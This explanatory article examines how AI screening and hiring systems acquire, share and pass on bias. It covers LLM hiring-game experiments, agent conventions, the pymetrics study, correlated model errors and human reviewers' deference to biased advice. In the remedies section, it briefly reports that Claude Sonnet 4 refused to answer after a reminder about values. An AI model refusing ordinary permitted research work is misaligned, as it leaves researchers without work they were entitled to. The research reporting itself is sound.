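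A simulated player who chose at random estimated all the groups more accurately than the reward-seeking player did. When the groups differed, the reward-seeking player found the best one and judged most groups accurately. Seeking rewards is therefore sensible, but it can produce false beliefs when every option is good. Across two online experiments with 2,404 people, participants also formed inaccurate impressions of groups that were equal.

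The hiring game adds job types, so early luck can lead a player to hire different groups for different types of job. A player might keep hiring the same group for one type until a hire fails. There are about ten jobs of each type, and each hire has a 90% chance of succeeding, so the group that happened to be hired first gets every job of that type about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A single failure can also shut a group out of a type of job for the rest of the game.

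Any strategy wins 36 points on average, so exploring more could not have raised the average score, and in that sense the models did nothing wrong. The harm falls on the applicants, because a Weki who would have made a good doctor never gets the chance. The models also had no way to determine that the groups were equal. If one group had been better, a model that stuck with its first success might have missed it.

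Wu and colleagues tested this by giving each group a 90% success rate in its best type of job and rates of 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After the game, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed at a given job. The models named the best group 26.3% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, and playing 80 rounds instead of 40 didn't help. The researchers attribute this to too little exploration, but a model that explored perfectly would also have struggled. By the usual statistical standard, telling a 90% success rate from a 75% one takes about 97 hires from each group, and 40 rounds allow only two or three per group for each type of job.

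It is less clear why newer models sort more. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that better models draw more precise inferences from past results. By this account, after one Tufa succeeds as a doctor, a strong model hires another, while a weak model chooses more or less at random. This fits Claude 3 Haiku's near-random score, but the models also differ in many other ways.

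### Telling a learned bias from a latent one

A model might sort the groups because of what happened in the game, or because it already associated a name like "Tufa" with certain work. Wu and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing runs. Luck varies from run to run, so if the bias is learned, the model should assign the Tufa to be doctors in one run and janitors in another. If it comes from a latent preference, one the model had before the game, they should get the same jobs every time.

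Their group assignment stochasticity index compares the mix of jobs that a group got in different runs. It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no type of job in common. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. The researchers concluded that the models had learned their biases during each run.

However, the human score is a poor baseline because people sorted the groups less. If a model confined each group to one type of job and the arrangement was random in every run, a group would get the same type in a quarter of pairs of runs, so the index would average 0.75. OpenAI's o3 came close to confining each group to one type, but its index was only 0.48, which suggests that part of its arrangement recurred across runs.

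The clearest exception is Claude Sonnet 4. When it answered directly, it sorted the groups almost as strongly as o3, but its run-to-run index was 0.30, the lowest of all. When it reasoned first, the index was 0.61, the highest. In a separate test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash placed White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants in jobs stereotypically associated with those groups. Their run-to-run indices were 0.14 to 0.30, and Wu and colleagues attribute these low values mainly to existing stereotypes. By the same reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 probably had a preference about the invented groups before the game began.

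Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They asked five models to fill single jobs with no history, made 400 requests for each model and type of prompt, and calculated the stratification index of the combined choices. The results ranged from 0.026 to 0.234. Most of these are above chance, because random hiring would score about 0.02 over 400 choices. They describe the results as well below the random baseline, but that baseline of 0.25 applies only to 40 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, again when answering directly. A group that it rarely chose could have inflated the score, but the result doesn't show that the model started out neutral.

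A latent preference may come from the order in which the groups are listed rather than from their names. The published prompts always use the same order, so a model could be matching the first group with the first list of jobs. An auditor can test for this by changing the order and then the names. If the pattern follows the position in the list, the order is the cause.

### Which remedies worked

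Most of the remedies that Wu and colleagues tried did not work reliably. Reasoning before each answer reduced sorting in most of the leading models, but often by too little to rule out chance. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, made a statistically significant difference for only one of the four models they tested. That model, Qwen 2.5 72B, still sorted more than people did. Telling models to be fair, reminding them that they value equality, or describing the city as one that values diversity worked only some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer after the reminder about values.

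Changing the game had larger but uneven effects. When applicants succeeded only 10% of the time, the models had more reason to try other groups. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when it reasoned first, but was still 1.23 when it answered directly. GPT-4o was the fairest model under these conditions. With more realistic success rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, its index rose to 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

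Giving the models more information about each person also helped. In another version of the game, models placed refugees from four small indigenous peoples in Canadian cities. Adding each person's age cut the index by 0.43 on average, adding education cut it by 0.59, and adding both cut it by 0.70. Hair colour and tattoo shape, which should not matter to resettlement, together cut it by 0.42. The researchers assigned all these details at random, and the index measures only sorting by ethnic group. Some models may therefore have begun to sort people by education instead, which would appear as an improvement on this index.

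The most effective remedy was to reward the models for variety. The mayor paid a bonus for each hire:

bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires from the same group for that type of job)

The first Tufa in a type of job earned an extra point, the second earned half a point and the fourth earned a quarter of a point. With this bonus, nearly all the models sorted the groups less than random hiring would and less than people offered the same bonus did, but Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased.

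A bonus for variety changes what the models do, but they might still rate the groups differently if asked. It can also override real differences. Suppose a group with three earlier hires succeeds at a job 90% of the time, and a new group succeeds 30% of the time. If the bonus is 0.25 points for the familiar group and 1 point for the new one, the familiar group scores 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 on average and the new group scores 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so the bonus favours the applicant who will probably fail. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the bonus can lower the success rate when each group suits a different type of job. An employer that rewarded a screener for taking ethnic group into account could also face claims of disparate treatment. It could instead have the screener choose at random between equally qualified applicants, which also gives less familiar groups a chance.

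### Conventions among groups of agents

Companies increasingly run groups of AI agents, which are copies of a language model that make their own decisions and exchange messages with each other. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that such a group can settle on a biased convention even when its members show no bias individually.

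In one experiment, groups of 24 AI agents played a naming game. In each step, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five games, and the instructions did not mention a wider group. Each group still converged on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models tested.

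Over many runs, some letters won much more often than others, which would be unlikely if all letters were equally attractive. For two of the models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, this could be partly because individual agents already favoured certain letters on their first move. But groups of agents running Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured particular letters, even though the individual agents showed no significant preference on their first move.

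To find out how this happened, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, such as Q and M. On the first move, the agents chose both about equally often. They almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third move, a preference had appeared. After one particular history of two mismatches, agents chose M 84.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped Q and M throughout that history, agents chose Q only 45.1% of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q in the second case as often as M in the first. The favoured letter then produced more matches, which gave other agents more reason to choose it.

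So the individual agents were not entirely neutral, since they responded differently to the two letters once they had a history. Testing an agent with an empty memory could not reveal this, and could also have missed a very small preference on the first move. Testing one agent at the start of a conversation therefore does not show how a group of them will behave later.

Once a group had settled on a letter, it stayed with that letter unless the researchers added enough agents that always chose the other one. Fewer were needed when the group had settled on the less favoured letter. These conventions were harmless, but agents that screen applicants together could similarly settle on a harmful one, such as treating graduates of a particular college as weak.

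*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) studies a setting closer to an office. Agents first receive random tasks and talk to each other. Another agent then joins as their boss and assigns the work, and the agents rate one another. The study concludes that stereotypes may arise from the interactions as well as from training data. Here, too, repeated runs can help to distinguish these sources. If the same agent gets a reputation for incompetence in every run, its name or description may be the cause.

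### Records that reflect the system's own decisions

A bias can also persist because a system's decisions determine what data it receives next, which is known as a feedback loop. Police patrols are a common example. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either district records one crime a day. District A starts with 60 recorded crimes and district B with 40, because police patrolled A more in the past. A program now uses these records to decide where to send one patrol each day for the next 100 days:

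| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Patrol always goes to the district with more records | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Patrols are in proportion to the records | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Patrols are equal | 110 | 90 | 55% |

If the patrol always goes where the records are highest, the gap grows. If the program divides patrols in proportion to the records, the gap in shares never closes, even though the districts have equal crime. The program looks accurate because it predicts that 60% of new records will come from district A, and they do. Comparing the number of crimes recorded per patrol reveals the error, since it is the same in both districts. Reports from residents could also reveal it, if residents of both districts are equally likely to report a crime.

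An employer has the same problem, since it rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done. If a screener wrongly rates a group as poor workers and the employer hires none of them, no later result can correct the mistake. Retraining the screener on the employer's records would then reinforce the bias, because the screener would inherit it from the data.

Human judgement can be part of a feedback loop. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann) models a company in which people prefer candidates similar to themselves and new hires later join the hiring committee. Each round of hiring can therefore change how the next committee rates candidates. The company sees only these biased ratings, so collecting more of them will not reveal a candidate's true value.

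### Users who adopt a model's bias

People who work with a biased system may become more biased themselves. Glickman and Sharot tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. People answered "more sad" about 53% of the time, a slight bias. A neural network trained on these answers answered "more sad" about 65% of the time, so training had amplified the bias.

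A new group of people then judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time, compared with about one time in nine when the answers came from other people. The share of "more sad" judgments they made before seeing the network's answer for each set of faces also rose, from about 50% to about 56%. The participants had therefore picked up the bias themselves, as well as deferring to the network on individual answers. Copying a biased recommendation is a separate problem from absorbing the bias, although the same reviewer can do both.

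Another of their experiments concerned race and gender. The image generator Stable Diffusion depicted financial managers as White men about 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and picked a White man 32% of the time before seeing such images and 38% afterwards. If those people then wrote captions or rated answers for the next model, the bias could return to the training data, though the experiments did not test this. They also measured judgements soon after exposure, so they don't establish how long the effect lasts in ordinary use.

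### What to log and what to repeat

A deployed system has only one history, and any single history may contain an odd pattern by chance. An auditor therefore needs records detailed enough to reconstruct what the system saw, and a copy that can run again from the start:

| Possible cause | What to log | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Early luck | Every option, choice and result, in order, and the system's memory at the time | Many runs from an empty memory, with results in a different order |
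| A latent preference | The exact wording and order of the options | The same runs with new names and a different order |
| A convention among agents | Every agent's messages and memory | Many new groups of agents, each from an empty memory |
| Records that depend on past decisions | Which cases the system examined or passed over | Decisions on a random sample of the cases it would normally pass over |
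| Users who adopt the bias | Users' judgements before they see the system's answer | The same judgements in periods without the system |

The quickest check is to give a paired test to two copies of the system, one with its current memory and one with an empty memory. If only the copy with the current memory is biased, the bias formed in use. If both are equally biased, the auditor should look for the cause in the training or the prompt. To find which part of the history contributes to the bias, the auditor can delete one entry at a time, or reverse a few early results and rerun the system from that point.

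Testing groups of agents for bias takes many runs. Every group settles on something, so a single run, however long, can't show whether the outcome was due to chance. If a group chooses between two letters and one of them wins 30 of 40 runs, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 450 sets of 40 runs if both letters were equally likely to win.

Random samples take time to collect. Suppose an employer makes 1,000 borderline decisions a month and settles 5% of them at random, which yields 50 cases a month. Telling a success rate of 50% from one of 40% requires 770 cases, or about 15 months of decisions. It would take longer if the two groups differed in size or the employer had to wait for results.

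### From games to real hiring

The hiring game differs from real recruitment in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. The models received no information about applicants except which of four groups they belonged to, and the prompt stated that jobs may require different skills. Real applications contain qualifications, and the models sorted applicants by group less when they had relevant facts about each person. The models also received each result immediately, whereas an employer may wait a year to learn how well a new hire performs. If a screener handles each application in a separate conversation and receives no results, this kind of bias cannot form.

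The effect does not seem to be limited to the original game. The models also sorted people strongly when they settled refugees (an average index of 1.13) and assigned military recruits to camps (1.26), tasks with no points to win. Sorting persisted when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash worked as agents that made each assignment with a software tool. These are simulations, so they show that the tendency is common among the models tested, but not how often it affects real applicants. The risk is greatest for systems that carry a memory from one decision to the next, and developers are adding memory to more products.

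In the version with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, the models gave the same groups similar jobs in run after run, so existing stereotypes about these groups seem to have mattered more than luck. In real hiring, a stereotype could determine which group gets the first chance at a job. Most of those hires would succeed because most applicants are capable, and the results would then appear to confirm the stereotype. If the bias were removed from the training data, early successes would still lead to more hiring from the same group, but luck would determine which group that was.

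## Checking whether other systems share the same bias

When one employer's screening system wrongly rejects an applicant, they can apply elsewhere, but this helps little if the next employer's system makes the same mistake. The risk is greatest under algorithmic monoculture, where many organisations use the same model or vendor to make decisions. Systems from different suppliers can also share a bias, so an investigator who finds a bias in one system needs to work out why it might recur in others.

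### Why biases recur

Similar biases turn up in hiring, medicine, lending and policing, for at least five possible reasons. The right fix depends on which one applies. For instance, changing vendors won't help if the cause is data that every vendor uses.

Most leading language models learned partly from the same public sources, such as Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Many developers also fine-tune on the same public examples, and image models often share collections of photographs. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found, in tests on standard fairness datasets, that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often. If a shared source causes a bias, the bias should appear in unrelated models that used that source and be absent from similar models that didn't.

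Systems may also share a vendor or a base model, because few organisations can afford to build their own. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used the same résumé-screening service. Identical arbitrary mistakes can be a sign of a shared base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Systems with the same base model do not always share biases. In the 2022 experiments, the effect depended on how developers adapted the model. To test whether the base model is the cause, an investigator can swap it and keep everything else the same.

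Developers working independently may choose the same proxy because it is already in the records. Hospitals record costs, police record arrests, and lenders have credit histories, which contain little information about people who have never borrowed. A bias from a proxy should persist across vendors and datasets but shrink when developers choose a better target, as it did when researchers replaced medical cost as the target.

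Systems that pass the same approval test can share the biases it misses, even though the test didn't create them. Under New York City's guidance on hiring audits, for example, auditors apparently should merge a vendor's data from many employers, which can hide gaps in individual jobs. If a group of systems all pass the usual test but all fail a different one, the usual test is probably missing a bias they share.

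Finally, the data may accurately record a real inequality. If one group is poorer, its members may have worse health and miss more loan payments, so systems with different data, vendors and targets will all show a gap. This gap should also appear in a careful direct measurement, such as a medical examination, and a better proxy won't remove it. Whether it is fair to act on the gap depends on the system's purpose. A hospital should offer more care to a sicker group, but a lender that turns away everyone from a poor district will reject many people who would have repaid.

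### Four million applications to one vendor

The largest study of a shared vendor covers pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The models scored applicants from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5, which was 58.2% of applicants to the average position.

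The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's selection rate failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. Because they tested hundreds of positions, they used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate across all positions (White applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
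| Positions with adverse impact, among those with enough data | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| People who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if selected at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. Most of these applications would have had the same result without the disparity, so the last row is a better measure of the disparity's size.

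The pooled figures showed no adverse impact because the lowest ratio of selection rates, 52.5% to 58.3%, is 0.90. Pooling probably hid gaps more by diluting them than by cancelling out gaps in opposite directions. In the positions with adverse impact, Black applicants' selection rate was about 29 percentage points below the top group's (11,513 / 39,986), but three quarters of their applications went to other positions. Only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants, so few large gaps ran in the opposite direction.

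The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model, and the models did not use names or résumés. The researchers do not know what caused the disparities. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), co-author Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and says the employees used to train the models were probably not very diverse. If the games are responsible, the disparities should also appear at employers with diverse staff, but if the choice of employees is responsible, they should vary with the make-up of the staff.

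### Rejected everywhere

Some people who apply to several employers will be rejected by all of them by chance, so researchers need to know how often to expect this. If four employers each independently reject half their applicants, all four will reject the same person 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴).

Shared scoring raises the share of applicants rejected by every employer, even if each employer still rejects half. Suppose an applicant plays the games once and four employers use the results. Half of applicants get results that give them a 70% chance of rejection at each employer, and the other half have a 30% chance. All four employers then reject (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴) / 2, or 12.4%, of applicants. If the employers use the same score and cut-off, they all reject the same 50%.

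| | Rejected by all of 4 employers | Rejected by all of 10 employers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 6.25% | 0.1% |
| Partly shared scoring | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Same score and cut-off | 50% | 50% |

Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, the models rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. If every position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers calculated a more precise baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed figure exceeded it for every number of applications. The 4% figure represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions.

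Forty-two models were in use at more than one company, but few people applied to two companies that used the same one, so most of the excess must come from different models that scored people similarly. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications.

### Objections to the hiring study

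The most serious objection is that Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' qualifications. In US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't show how much of a disparity is unjustified. The objection is stronger for repeated rejection. In the example of partly shared scoring, the group with a 70% chance of rejection could be less qualified, and the arithmetic would be the same.

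The researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. All 939 people with usable results received at least 52 recommendations, so no one was rejected by every model. Repeated rejection therefore did not mean that the vendor's models would reject someone for every job, though that person could still have been unsuitable for the jobs they applied to. When the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic range of positions, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

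They also analysed an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in qualifications that could make several employers reject the same person. The comparison therefore cannot show whether shared scoring or qualifications caused the excess of such rejections at pymetrics. A better test would follow the same real applicants across employers that use different vendors.

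The study also covers only one vendor and one type of assessment, and its data end in 2022. Other vendors' résumé screeners could behave differently, and the researchers say their results may not generalise. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers expect this to make their counts too low, because it left many positions with too little data to test. But the selection rates could be wrong in either direction if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

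The researchers also knew only whom the system recommended, not whom employers interviewed or hired. They argue that employers probably rejected most people without a recommendation, since the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read. This is plausible, but employers used the scores in different ways. In earlier research on smaller applicant pools, recruiters shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18–31% of the time. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

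### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Employers that screen applicants with language models can choose from many companies' models, but these models' errors overlap. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers that look right or mistakes in the answer key, which would affect accurate models most.

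The overlap extends to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

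p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. This rises to 8.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. In their tests, same-family pairs both accepted 9.8% of false statements, and cross-family pairs both accepted 8.9%. With another type of classifier, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The accuracy of each model can therefore matter more than whether the models come from different families.

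Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the share expected from the pairwise correlations.

Shared mistakes on maths problems don't show that models share a bias against a group. Bone and colleagues tested for such a bias more directly by asking ten open models from ten companies to choose between two job candidates, and varying the race, gender and age of one of them. After post-training, all ten models disfavoured older candidates, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

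The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. If each model's preference were a coin toss, this would happen about 1% of the time (11 / 1,024). It happened 5.6% of the time before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. Most of the increase seems to come from greater agreement about qualifications, because the correlation between models' overall preferences rose by 0.377 while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.092. But the models also shared an age bias, excluding 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones with the same qualifications. This bias grew during post-training in eight of the ten models, so shared fine-tuning data or methods may be the cause, though the experiment did not test this.

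Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 20 employers were hiring for the same job and each interviewed its top 25% of applicants. If the employers had chosen independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75²⁰). When the employers used different language models, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because some of the applicants may have been poor candidates for the job.

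### Checking a purchased system

An employer should ask the vendor for each group's selection rate and number of applicants in each of the employer's own positions, rather than trust a product because they read that someone has audited it, as Bana told Smith buyers tend to do. It should also ask what the system predicts, which base model it uses, whether other employers use the same version, and how long the vendor keeps applicants' scores. Bana recommends regularly letting a random subset of applicants through the screener to see how they do, since the work may change faster than the algorithm.

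To find out whether two systems share mistakes, the employer can run both on the same applications. Suppose each system rejects half the applicants. If their decisions were independent, both would reject the same 25%, but they actually reject the same 40%. This overlap could mean only that both systems recognise weak applicants. To check, the employer can ask experienced staff to rate the applications without seeing the systems' scores. If each system rejects 20% of the applicants whom staff rate highly, independent mistakes would lead both to reject the same 4%. If both reject the same 12%, the systems probably share mistakes, and comparing this figure between groups of applicants shows which groups the shared mistakes affect most. Staff may have the same bias as the systems, so this check can miss some shared mistakes.

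Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They give two models a pair of statements that can't both be true, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. An employer could do the same with "Applicant A is better qualified than applicant B" and the reverse. The check would miss a consistent prejudice, because two models that always rate the younger applicant higher would never contradict themselves.

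### One model or several

The case for variety across employers goes back to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which proved that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives when only one employer uses it. If two employers hire in turn from the same ranking, an error near the top can mislead both. A second employer that makes its own assessment may notice a good applicant whom the first ranking missed.

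In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. Suppose two employers each hire one of three applicants, and all rankings are equally likely. If the employers share one ranking, a given applicant gets no job in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If they use separate rankings, that applicant gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, which is also a third. They add that bias may be easier to find and remove when every decision depends on one algorithm.

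This argument works for jobs but not necessarily for screening. Software like pymetrics recommends everyone above a cut-off, so when employers share scoring, the number of people none of them considers can rise even if the number of jobs stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan reply that consideration is worth little to someone who doesn't get hired. But the same people may miss out on consideration each time, and long unemployment can make it harder to find work later.

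Applicants can also benefit from a shared model. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, people who found jobs got jobs they liked better when all employers used one model, because the top applicants received several offers and could choose. Employers did best when each used a recent model from a different company. These models were more alike than randomly selected ones, but their greater accuracy more than made up for that.

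A single employer could also have several models vote on each applicant. Models that make the same mistakes are worth fewer independent votes than their number suggests:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%. But *SynthAVE* (2026) found that a panel of 21 judges, worth only about 2.6 votes, outperformed every individual judge. A panel worth only a few independent votes can therefore still help, depending on the task and on how much better the best model is than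 the rest. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how far developers can train models to avoid each other's errors while keeping them accurate.

Voting can also strengthen a bias that the models share. Suppose nine models choose between two equally qualified candidates, and each picks the younger one 55% of the time. If their votes are otherwise independent, the majority will pick the younger candidate 62% of the time. An employer should therefore run paired tests on the panel's final decision as well as on each model.

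## Testing what human reviewers catch and miss

If AI systems from different companies share a bias, a second system may not catch it, and many employers therefore rely on human reviewers. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. In experiments, however, reviewers have often made decisions that reproduced a system's bias. The clearest cases of reviewers correcting a system come from child welfare.

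### How far biased advice changes decisions

Wilson and colleagues had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 jobs, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates for an interview. Two candidates were White, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four had similarly good work histories. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which someone picked him. In every remaining scenario, the participant had picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

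Everyone began without advice, then saw simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied preferences that the researchers had measured in real language models, or reversed them. The severe bias recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For high-status jobs, people followed the advice closely:

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people picked more White candidates |
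|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

For low-status jobs, people followed severely biased advice about 85% of the time. A reviewer who picks more White candidates than others 90% of the time interviews 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the others. The ratio of those rates is 0.58, which fails the four-fifths rule because it is below 0.8.

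However, the four candidates were equally good, so following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. A sensible reviewer might use a recommendation to break a tie, and could defend each choice. The experiment shows that biased advice can influence choices between equally good candidates, but not that people would accept a clearly weaker candidate because an AI recommended him.

People who thought little of the AI's advice were only partly protected from its bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by just 4% on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it ran against them. This finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs to be replicated. If it holds, reviewers may be more likely to miss bias that doesn't fit a familiar stereotype.

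Some participants took an implicit association test before the screening, and the others took it afterwards. The test estimates how strongly people associate a racial group with high or low status by timing how quickly they sort words and pictures. Taking it first increased choices that went against stereotypes, such as picking Black candidates for high-status jobs, by about 13%. This is weak evidence for using the test as training, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant and people's scores on the test did not predict their choices. The estimate also combined scenarios with and without AI advice, so the test may have changed how people think about race and status without helping them resist an AI's advice.

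Professionals with money at stake followed advice much less. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were drawn from 528 other people who had already done an arithmetic task and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

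About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

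The professionals were equally likely to follow either model. They chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two steps apart, but the advice still changed whom they chose. Professionals without advice favoured women. Those advised by the fair model showed no gender preference, while the generic model led professionals to favour men and discriminate against Italians. The fair model did not reduce the bias by nationality.

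Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion (giving a machine's advice too little weight) rather than automation bias. Most would have earned more by always following the grades. But the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test their models on, so following the grades may have paid better here than it would with new applicants.

They also report that professionals overrode the fair model in favour of the kinds of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. The same pattern can appear when advice has an equal effect whichever applicant it favours, so it isn't enough to show that people accept advice selectively. Suppose a manager working alone picks the German applicant 55% of the time, and a recommendation in either direction shifts that by five points. The manager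 then follows 60% of recommendations for Germans and 50% of recommendations for Italians, although both had the same effect. The professionals' own preferences had about as much influence with AI advice as without it, which fits the simpler explanation that the advice had an equal effect in both directions.

In both experiments, a rate of 50% would mean that the advice had no effect, so 90% and 55% are far apart. Part of the difference is probably because Wilson and colleagues' candidates were equally good, whereas the pairs in the other study differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals other grounds for choosing. An employer therefore can't assume that its own reviewers will agree with the advice at the rate found in one experiment.

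### Wrong grades labelled as an AI's

A reviewer's mistakes are easier to identify when the task has one clearly right answer. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10, with a list marking each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that either an AI or a colleague had given the 5, then asked what grade the teacher would give.

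The outcome measure was the difference between the teacher's grade and the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh grade (fair grade 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Lenient grade (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

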